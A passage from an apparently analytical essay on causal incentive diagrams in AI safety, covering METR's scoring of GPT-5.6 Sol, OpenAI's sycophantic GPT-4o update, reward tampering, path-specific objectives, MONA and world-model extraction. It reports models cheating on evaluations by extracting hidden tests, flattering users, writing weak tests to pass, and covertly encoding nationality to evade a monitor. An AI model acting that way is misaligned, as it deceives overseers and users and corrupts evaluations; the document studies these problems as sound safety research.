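Some of the evidence goes beyond behaviour. Another of Anthropic's cards includes a review of the training data, though under "Primary behavioral evidence". *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search of the model's internal activity for patterns linked to deception and other concepts. Developers are evidently willing to use difficult methods that examine more than behaviour, so it is less likely that habit alone keeps them from using causal graphs.

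### Three scores from the same runs

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that behavioural evaluation does not entirely avoid the problem of choosing variables, though it would have a large advantage if it did. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

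Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

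| How METR scored attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is more than twenty times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the highest would put it far ahead.

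An invented example shows how the scoring rule produces such a gap. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 out of 10, and the task is beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the task is well within the horizon. If the cheating runs are excluded, the rate is 3 out of 6, and the task is exactly at the horizon.

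The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases, but the outcome variable differs. Under one rule, success means solving the task as intended, while under another it means either solving the task or cheating. The coding agent's graph has the same distinction, between correct code and passing tests. Excluding the runs with cheating may also leave an unrepresentative set of tasks. When METR did this, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

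METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

Even so, the variable problem is smaller here than in incentive analysis. METR had to decide what counted as success, but it didn't have to list every way a model might achieve it. METR learned that the secret tests and hidden source code were relevant when it detected the model seeking them. An analyst drawing a graph would have had to think of both in advance. METR could also score the same runs in three ways and publish the disagreement.

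The choice of test conditions can also affect the result. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how someone is testing or scoring them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But whether a model believes it is being tested is also a variable, and testers may set it without meaning to.

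### The sycophancy that passed the tests

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update the following Monday. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

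OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update kept OpenAI's existing reward signals and added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

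OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It trusted the positive signals from users over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

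The user trial had much the same fault as the new reward signal. Both measured whether people liked the responses, so a model that pleased people too much would do well on both.

A diagram of the reward signals, with the model's response as the decision and the combined reward as the utility, could have prompted reviewers to ask before training what could raise each signal. Users can give a thumbs-up because an answer is helpful, but also because they are pleased to hear that they are right. If real users rate responses as the model trains, a path runs from the response through the user's pleasure to the reward, so the test permits an incentive to please users.

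The result depends on details that OpenAI doesn't give. If the company trained a reward model on past ratings, the path test would rule out an incentive to influence users' feelings. That would be falsely reassuring, as with the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, and the reviewer would need a mechanised causal graph to see the problem.

The graph would also have missed the change in weights, which is central to OpenAI's explanation. Suppose $M$ is the score from the primary signal, $R$ is the score from user ratings, and $w$ is the weight on ratings, so that

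$$U = (1 - w)M + wR.$$

In a made-up example, a frank reply scores 0.9 on $M$ and 0.5 on $R$, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 on $M$ and 0.9 on $R$.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.43, but the arrows are the same for every weight between 0 and 1. OpenAI says it generally considers whether users like the responses when choosing reward signals, so there may well have been a path through users' approval before the update. If so, the verdict would have been "possible" both before and after, and would not have shown that the balance had shifted. A measure of the incentive's strength might have helped, but PyCID doesn't have one, and calculating it would have required numbers like those in the table.

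All of this is hindsight. A reviewer in early 2025 could have drawn many other paths to the reward, and most of them might never have caused trouble. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so a reviewer could easily have thought to include it, which counts somewhat in the diagram's favour. But a reviewer could also have written "users may reward flattery" without drawing a diagram.

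OpenAI responded mainly by improving its evaluations. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Now that the company knows what to look for, a test can show how sycophantic each new model is, which the graph can't.

### Missing tools or missing inputs

The rival explanation is that nobody built better tools because the inputs were missing. A program can apply the path test only to a graph someone has supplied, and nobody has a reliable way to produce one for language-model agents. Causal discovery software can't solve this because the procedure in Carey and colleagues' tutorial uses it only in the second step, after someone has chosen the variables.

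PyCID's history fits both explanations. People may have stopped using the method because its software stagnated, or its developers may have stopped working on the software because few people had graphs to put into it. The project's priorities may also have played a part. Carey describes his thesis as conceptual and theoretical, with no experiments on AI systems, and a researcher doing that kind of work has little need for a program that reads training code.

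For language-model agents in use, missing inputs seem to be the better explanation. Analysts always had good general libraries and could easily run the path test, but no software could have shown them which outside systems an agent might reach. A language model could draft a graph from a description of the task, but someone would still have to check it.

The practical explanation is more convincing for training set-ups. OpenAI knew which reward signals it had added to GPT-4o's training and could have found out what information each one used. A tool could have drawn that part of the graph from the training configuration, leaving the reviewer to add the users' reactions. If such a tool existed and developers ignored it, habit would be a better explanation than it is now.

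## The view that the method is an aid to design review

Defenders of causal incentive analysis expect it to be useful for training set-ups. The shortage of applications to finished language models doesn't surprise them, because they see the method as a tool for reviewing a design before anyone builds the system. At that stage the designers still choose the reward, the observations and the training loop. They can draw many of the arrows in the causal diagram straight from their plans, and delete an arrow by changing the plans.

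The university's grade predictor is a simple case. It had an incentive to respond to race because it saw each applicant's high school. Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school, which rules the incentive out. The same diagram also shows that race has value of information in the new design, so the predictor would use race if it could. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so through an unexpected correlation between race and the data it still receives.

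Defenders also value the diagrams as a precise language for comparing designs. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) redraws many of the best-known proposals for safe AI in one notation. Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, both have an agent learn what a person wants, and it is hard to tell from a verbal description how they differ. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and the feedback trains a model that computes the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts in the same environment as the agent, which observes those actions but never sees the rewards. A reviewer can see in the reward modelling diagram a path from the agent's behaviour through the person's feedback to the reward, which means the agent may have an incentive to influence that feedback.

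### Reward tampering and its remedy

In practice, a physical system computes an agent's reward, and an agent that can alter this system may get more reward by doing so than by doing its task. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually treat the reward function as fixed, but *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents this problem by giving the reward function its own node at each time step.

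As an invented example, suppose a robot can either clean a room or rewrite the program that computes its reward. The original program gives 10 points for a clean room and none for a dirty one. The rewritten program gives 100 points whatever the room looks like.

| Action | Room afterwards | Score from the program as it stands afterwards | Score from the program as it stood before |
|---|---|---|---|
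| Clean | Clean | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the program | Dirty | 100 | 0 |

If the program as it stands after the robot acts computes the reward, the robot's best action is to rewrite the program. The robot then has an instrumental control incentive on the program. If only the program were changed back to what it would have been had the robot cleaned, the reward would fall from 100 to 0, because the room would still be dirty.

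The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent simulates the future that each plan would lead to, and scores all of these futures with the reward function it has at the time of choosing. In the example, cleaning now scores 10 and rewriting scores 0. The redesign removes one arrow, from the later program to the reward:

```
Original design
  action --> room ----------> reward
  action --> later program -> reward

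Redesign
  action --> room ----------> reward <-- earlier program
  action --> later program
```

The robot can still rewrite its program, but it gains nothing by doing so, and the path test rules out the incentive. The designers needed to know which version of the program computed the score, which they had chosen themselves. They could rule out the incentive without knowing how likely the robot was to discover the trick or how much it would have gained.

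The result depends on the assumption that the reward function can't directly influence the rest of the environment. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, note that work on reward tampering often assumes this. It may be false for the robot. If the robot's later behaviour follows the later program, that program affects how clean the room is next week, which the earlier program also scores. A path through the later program then reappears, and the robot may have an incentive to stop anyone from changing its program. Designers who want to be able to correct a bad reward function would have to deal with that path as well.

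The analysis also needs the right nodes. A standard diagram has a single node for the state of the environment, which would cover both the room and the program. The path test would then permit an incentive on the state both before and after the redesign, so the analyst couldn't see the improvement. Giving the room and the program separate nodes shows the difference. Choosing nodes is less of a problem in a design review than for an unfamiliar system, because the designers are already worried about the program and know to give it a node.

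### Path-specific objectives

Scoring a robot's plans with its earlier program is similar to rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. In both cases the system can still affect something, but the designers compute its reward as though it hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues turn this idea into a general training method called the path-specific objective.

Farquhar and colleagues designed it for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy for a system to manipulate if it has an incentive to. People's political beliefs are an example. A company could try to specify which beliefs its users should hold and reward the recommender for producing them, but few people would want it to. Farquhar and colleagues would rather ensure that the recommender gains nothing by changing those beliefs.

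To do this, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$. For each action $a$ that the system considers, they calculate

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the utility of doing $a$ if the delicate variable $Z$ took the value it would have had under the default action. The definition of an instrumental control incentive makes a similar swap to find out whether an incentive exists. Here the swap is part of the training objective. Because $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on which action the system picks, no path runs from its choice through $Z$ to its reward.

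A toy problem illustrates the effect. An agent gets a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10.

Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the rewards as if the person were still on the path. The short way is worth nothing, even if the agent pushes the person off it, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it can respond to the person's position without having a reason to change it. The agent's lower reward is not a defect, because the reward function left out the harm to the person.

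Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose which articles to show and get a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to come back, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Training lasts 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

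The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty by giving good recommendations. They changed the score that decides which networks survive, calculating it as though the network had not influenced anyone's preferences. They tried three estimates of what those preferences would have been:

- the preferences users had at the start;
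- the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random articles;
- a simple rule under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step.

In runs with 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the one based on random articles did slightly better than the others. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and the extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to training time. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift as curves but give no figure for the reduction.

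Users' tastes still drifted, because in this simulation even random recommendations change them. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing the same topics. Removing the incentive to manipulate users therefore makes a system safe only if its behaviour without that incentive is also harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They consider proving that any real environment has it an open challenge, and point out that several earlier proposals relied on it without saying so.

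The experiment is encouraging but limited evidence that the method can aid design review. The researchers had a complete simulator, so they knew every variable and could calculate what would have happened under other recommendations. They note that experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs, except for effects within one time step, although a simulator or further assumptions can. They also list choosing the nodes as a difficulty in real settings, "where it is unclear how to carve up reality". The method's proponents therefore accept much of the case against it in the earlier sections.

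### A redesign that passed the test too easily

The main counterexample to the design-review defence is the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. It passes the path test, but Kenton and colleagues showed that it may still adapt to how people can be influenced, depending on how the engineers trained the click predictor.

In another invented example, users click on 40 per cent of apolitical posts. They click on 30 per cent of political posts when they see them singly, but on 70 per cent when a feed full of political posts agitates them. The engineers train a predictor on past clicks and reward the recommender for predicted clicks.

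| How past users reacted | What the predictor learned from | Predicted clicks, political | Predicted clicks, apolitical | What the recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political feeds agitated them | Clicks in whole feeds | 70% | 40% | Political posts |
| Political feeds left them calm | Clicks in whole feeds | 30% | 40% | Apolitical posts |
| Either | Clicks on posts shown singly | 30% | 40% | Apolitical posts |

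The ordinary causal influence diagram is the same for every row. When the recommender learns from clicks on whole feeds, its policy depends on whether political feeds agitated past users, even though nobody gave it explicit information about agitation. If current users react as past users did, the recommender will agitate them.

The path test was right in a narrow sense. Once the predictor is fixed, changing a current user's opinions doesn't affect the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. But the designers wanted a recommender that didn't exploit users' capacity for agitation, and the missing path gave false reassurance about that. Training the predictor on posts shown one at a time, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, solves the problem in this example.

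Kenton and colleagues' repair is to trust the path test only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. To apply it, a reviewer must check which variables affect which and also ask, for every variable except the decision, where its rule came from and whether that rule would have been different if another variable's rule had been different. For predicted clicks, the reviewer must find out what data trained the predictor, who produced the data, and what those people had seen beforehand.

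A reward written in code passes this check if it never changes. It seems to fail if engineers keep adjusting it in light of users' reactions, because this makes the rule for the reward depend on the rule for those reactions. Learned reward models are a more common difficulty, because they learn their rule from people's judgements. Under the repair, the reviewer should not rely on the path test for these models.

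Kenton and colleagues think the condition is often reasonable, since researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. But they show that this assumption fails when agents are part of the process that generates the data, and give sociological data and data from reinforcement-learning agents in training as likely examples. Recommenders and chatbots depend on these kinds of data. The repair therefore makes the path test more trustworthy by excluding many of the designs that people would most like to review. Mechanised graphs might support a more general test that covers these designs, but Kenton and colleagues leave that to future work.

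### Myopic training with approval

Sebastian Farquhar also led a more recent test of the design-review idea, with language models. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They use causal influence diagrams to state and prove what the method achieves, and thank Everitt for conversations about applying the framework.

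Its target is reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action prepares the ground for a later payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. At step $i$, it favours the action that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and maximises

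$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only through steps the overseer thinks are good, and the overseer must judge them without seeing how they turn out.

In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from an action through all later states to later rewards. In the diagram for MONA, the reward for an action has no incoming arrows from later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has control incentives on the current state, immediate reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. Because the incentive on approval remains, the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action.

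They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, giving both the same rewards. The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, in two-step episodes. The third used a small simulated grid.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Very simple tests, and code that did badly on independent tests | Lower reward in training, but better code |
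| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Text that secretly signalled nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | A block in front of the camera, then both blocks in the hole | One block in the hole |

In the programming task, the model earned its first reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9. The code then earns 1.0 if the tests are simple and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 1.9 for simple tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours simple tests. MONA counts only the first reward when the model writes its tests. Both kinds of test then score 0.9, so the model has no incentive to make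 them easy.

The loan task provides the most direct causal evidence. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both the ordinarily trained model and the MONA model soon learned to avoid the penalty. The ordinarily trained model still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, its summary for the Welsh applicant mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while its summary for the English applicant stressed how little disposable income was left. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't change.

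A further experiment showed that the benefit can easily disappear. The researchers had a frozen copy of a model complete the loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval instead of an overseer's judgement. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Basing approval on the frozen model's decision had restored a path from the summary through a later decision to the reward.

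Farquhar and colleagues also warn about basing approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the summary. This is much the same mistake as rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, because a reward based on an accurate forecast of a bad outcome measure favors the same behavior as a reward based on the measure itself.

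Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limitations. It will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. It can't easily discover good strategies that people don't understand, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. It also doesn't prevent reward hacking within one step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test answers. They considered it probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first. They developed it for systems whose plans people might no longer be able to check.

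MONA is probably the best evidence for the design-review view, since the diagram led to a definite prediction about two training methods and the experimental results matched it. But the diagram's contribution was modest. Farquhar and colleagues call the proof straightforward once the diagram is drawn, and trace the idea of training on approval to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano. The diagram made the claim exact, showed which incentive remained, and explains why outcome-based approval failed. Researchers could still have invented the method and run the experiments without causal influence diagrams.

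### A proof about honest answers

Some uses of the diagrams don't require a graph of a real system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses them to prove a limit on training models to report what they believe.

In one of the paper's examples, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. The model could learn to report its own best guess or to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, a capable model earns full reward either way. The two policies give different answers only later, when the model sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that reports its best guess calls the code incorrect, while one that predicts the engineer's answer calls it correct.

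The diagrams make this argument general. Developers can't directly observe some variables, called latent variables, so no arrow can run from those variables to the reward. Suppose a training method gives perfect feedback but doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. The paper proves that if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation, the method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator.

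For a design reviewer, the theorem means that improving the feedback can't by itself guarantee honesty, provided agents are selected only by how well they perform. The theorem covers a whole class of graphs, so the reviewer doesn't need to know which one describes a particular system. It assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers to one of them. The paper sets aside the possibility that an advanced agent uses different concepts, so it takes the choice of variables as given, although that choice is what makes causal incentive analysis hard to apply to trained models.

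### When designers don't control what the agent can reach

Designers can rule out an instrumental control incentive by cutting the path on either side of a variable, but they usually have more control over the side leading to the reward, because they decide what the reward depends on. The redesigned robot could still change its program, and the path-specific recommender could still change people's preferences, but neither effect counted towards the reward.

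MONA's theorem helps with language-model agents because nobody can list every state they might reach. The theorem covers all later states at once, including ones nobody has thought of, because nothing that happens after an action affects the reward for it. For this purpose, one broad variable for "the state of the world afterwards" is enough. Where designers can keep later events out of the reward, the case for using the method in design review is strong, even for language models.

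The method is weaker when the reward comes from something the agent can affect before the score is final. In the coding-agent example, making the test file read-only cut one path to the reward, but the designers couldn't tell from the reward function whether other paths remained. Human raters raise the same difficulty, because their judgement can depend on anything the agent shows them.

MONA has a version of this problem within each step. The overseer can judge a step that is one short message, but if the step is a script that runs for an hour on a machine with internet access, the agent can do a great deal before it ends, and the theorem permits incentives on all of it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the size at which a single step could be unacceptably dangerous. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for far more capable systems. Designers again need to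 know what the agent can affect in order to choose the step size.

Outside auditors would have even less information. Carey's thesis mentions a proposal to use incentive concepts in safety audits, and a developer's plans would be a natural place to start. But to apply Kenton and colleagues' repair, an auditor would need to know what data trained each reward model, how the developer had adjusted the rewards over time, and which systems the agent could reach. A diagram could help the auditor decide which records to ask for, but the developer would have to supply them.

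The defence is only a partly convincing explanation for the lack of applications. It explains why reports on finished models contain no causal diagrams, and design reviews inside companies may leave no public record. But developers plan new training runs all the time, and the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic changed the reward signals, which is the kind of decision the method is supposed to help with. The published successes come mostly from simulations and small experiments, often by researchers who had worked on the theory.

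## Whether the variables can be recovered from a trained system

An auditor who doesn't know what an agent can reach might find out from the agent's behaviour. A coding agent that gets tests to pass on many different machines has presumably learned much about what affects the result. If analysts could extract that knowledge as a causal graph, they wouldn't have to guess the arrows, and they might discover variables they had overlooked. Two theorems by Everitt and other Google DeepMind researchers lend this idea some support.

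### Reading a graph from how a system adapts

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if a system decides optimally under a large enough range of changes to its environment, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph. The reconstruction includes the probabilities and every variable that affects the system's utility, even variables the system never observes.

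The proof works by mixing interventions. In an invented example, a program predicts whether a machine will overheat, and earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With the cooling fan off, the machine overheats 80 per cent of the time. The analyst doesn't know this figure, but can describe any set of conditions to the program and see what it predicts.

The analyst describes a lottery. With probability $q$ the fan is off and the machine runs as usual, and otherwise someone forces the machine to stay cool. The chance of overheating is then $0.8q$, and an optimal program switches to predicting "overheats" when this passes one half, at $q = 0.625$. By trying many values of $q$, the analyst finds the switch and calculates

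$$P(\text{overheats} \mid do(\text{fan off})) = \frac{0.5}{0.625} = 0.8.$$

A similar lottery with the fan on, in which someone sometimes forces the machine to overheat, might give 0.2. The two figures differ, so the fan affects overheating, and the analyst draws an arrow. In the general proof, the analyst starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes.

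The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- the decision affects the utility only directly, and not by changing anything else that matters to it;
- the best decision depends on the state of the environment;
- the system copes with changes to every environment variable, and with random mixtures of those changes;
- the list of variables includes every common cause;
- the analyst knows the utility function.

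Even then the theorem holds for "almost all" environments, because causal effects can cancel out exactly in a few finely tuned ones.

No real system decides optimally, so Richens and Everitt prove a second version for systems with some regret, the gap between a system's expected utility and the best possible. When the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may also lack arrows for weak effects. A missing arrow can remove a path, causing the path test to rule out an incentive that exists. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables.

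The first assumption excludes every variable that lies between the decision and the utility. In any graph that the theorem covers, the path test would therefore rule out all instrumental control incentives except the one on the utility itself. The theorem covers the university's grade predictor but not the recommender or the coding agent. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result, because the assumption mainly serves to simplify the proofs.

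The theorem also takes the variables as given. In a worked example, Richens and Everitt assume that the analyst knows the set of chance variables, and only the arrows and probabilities are unknown. The analyst in the overheating example learned about the fan by describing situations in which it was on or off. If a blocked vent also caused overheating and nobody had thought of it, the analyst would not have included it in any lottery, and the graph would have had no node for it.

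The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training will produce this knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that a system can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. A recommender trained only on logs in which political posts always agitate users faces the same limit as the company that kept the logs.

### Reading a world model from how a system pursues goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about systems that can pursue many goals in one environment. The theorem covers tasks in which the system's actions can change the world, which the earlier theorem excluded. In this paper, a world model is a table of probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, each the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

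The theorem describes a system's competence with two numbers. The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals that the system can handle in sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short, so that it achieves each goal with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. An analyst who can observe how such a system acts on different goals can estimate every entry in the table, with an error of at most

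$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Some values, calculated from this formula, show how it behaves:

| True probability | Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

A system that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of sub-goals. But the bottom row shows that the error for a rare event can be twice its probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that a system with limited competence may never have to learn about some unlikely transitions.

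The analyst extracts the model by giving the system a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot must press a button 100 times, and each press opens a door with a probability that the analyst doesn't know. With its first action, the robot bets either that the door will open at most $r$ times or that it will open more than $r$ times, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. If the true probability is 0.3, an optimal robot bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 29 or lower and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 30 or higher. The analyst raises $r$ until the robot changes its bet, and concludes that the probability is about 0.3. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, so the bound depends on the failure rate.

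This procedure needs only the system's behaviour, so an outside auditor could in principle use it without seeing the weights. But it assumes that the system pursues the goals the analyst gives it. If training had also given the robot a preference for closed doors, it would bet on "at most $r$" too early, and the analyst would underestimate the probability. Richens and colleagues note that their method finds the world model from the policy and the goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from the policy and the world model. An analyst studying a language model whose real goal is in doubt has the policy but not the goal or the world model.

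Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps.

| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
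| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though every group of agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. However, each agent planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction can work, but it doesn't test whether a system without a built-in model would learn one.

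For incentive analysis, the main gap is again that the analyst has to supply the variables. The theorem starts from a finite list of states that the system can fully observe. For the coding agent, a state would be a snapshot of everything on its machine, and the recovered model would give the probability of moving from one snapshot to another. Someone would still have to divide the snapshot into variables such as the code and the test file. The model would then show which actions change the test file. It still wouldn't settle every causal arrow, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction of causation between two variables at the same time step.

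The size of the table is also a problem. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and at a depth of 100 each can take about 100 queries. Nobody could list the states of a real computer, let alone ask about each one. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes the conditions. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information, because the proof needs only composite goals of two alternatives. These extensions make it more plausible that real systems meet the conditions, but a theorem about whether a system contains a model of given states doesn't show how to divide those states into variables.

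### What real systems know

Carey doubts that designers could use a system's own causal model to shape its incentives, partly because real systems can't respond well to every possible change and so don't always have the causal model that the 2024 theorem describes. Richens and Everitt accept that an analyst may learn less from a system that copes with fewer changes, but they expect that the analyst could still learn part of the graph.

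A trained system may not represent the variable its designers care about. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A recommender might predict clicks very well without distinguishing angry users from delighted ones, if both click equally often. Its designers would care about the difference, but they couldn't recover it from a system that had never needed to learn it.

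Carey's worry about knowledge spread over millions of weights applies less to the two theorems, because both use only the system's behaviour. It matters more when designers want to change a system, for example by training it with a path-specific objective.

He also argues that a complete model of interventions might not be enough. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) use a driver to explain the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. A driver can ask whether braking hard will avoid an accident, which is a question about an intervention. Asking afterwards whether braking prevented the accident is a counterfactual question, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without braking. The definition of an instrumental control incentive also relies on a counterfactual comparison.

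Suppose a recommender's users fall into two equal groups that nobody can tell apart. Group A clicks on political posts only when agitated, and group B only when calm. Political posts leave group A agitated and group B calm, so everyone clicks on them. Nobody clicks on apolitical posts, which could affect people in either of two ways.

| Effect of apolitical posts | Users left agitated | Clicks on political posts | Clicks on political posts if opinions were as apolitical posts would leave them |
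|---|---|---|---|
| A agitated, B calm | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A calm, B agitated | 50% | 100% | 0% |

In the top row the posts don't affect anyone's mood, and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. In the bottom row it has a strong one. If each user takes part only once, no experiment that sets the posts, the opinions or both can distinguish the two accounts. A recommender could encode the result of every such experiment, and act optimally on it, without encoding which account is true. Carey adds that a system has less reason to learn about situations that can't occur. An experimenter could tell the accounts apart by finding and recording what distinguishes the groups, but that adds a variable.

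### Finding hidden variables in data

Causal representation learning addresses the problem that the theorems leave out. Richens and Everitt describe its goal as learning representations of data that capture unknown causal structure. They present their theorem as a justification for the field, because any method that makes a system robust to many changes must involve learning such a representation. But even if we know that a system must contain this representation, we may still be unable to find it.

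A small linear example shows the difficulty. Suppose a recommender's users have two hidden moods, anger $a$ and excitement $e$, and a company records two scores:

$$x_1 = a + e, \qquad x_2 = a - e.$$

If the moods are independent and follow bell curves with a variance of 1, the two scores are also independent and follow bell curves, each with a variance of 2. The data fit equally well whether the hidden variables are anger and excitement or the two scores themselves, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

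Data from a changed environment can settle it. Suppose something makes people's anger vary more, raising its variance to 3, and leaves excitement alone.

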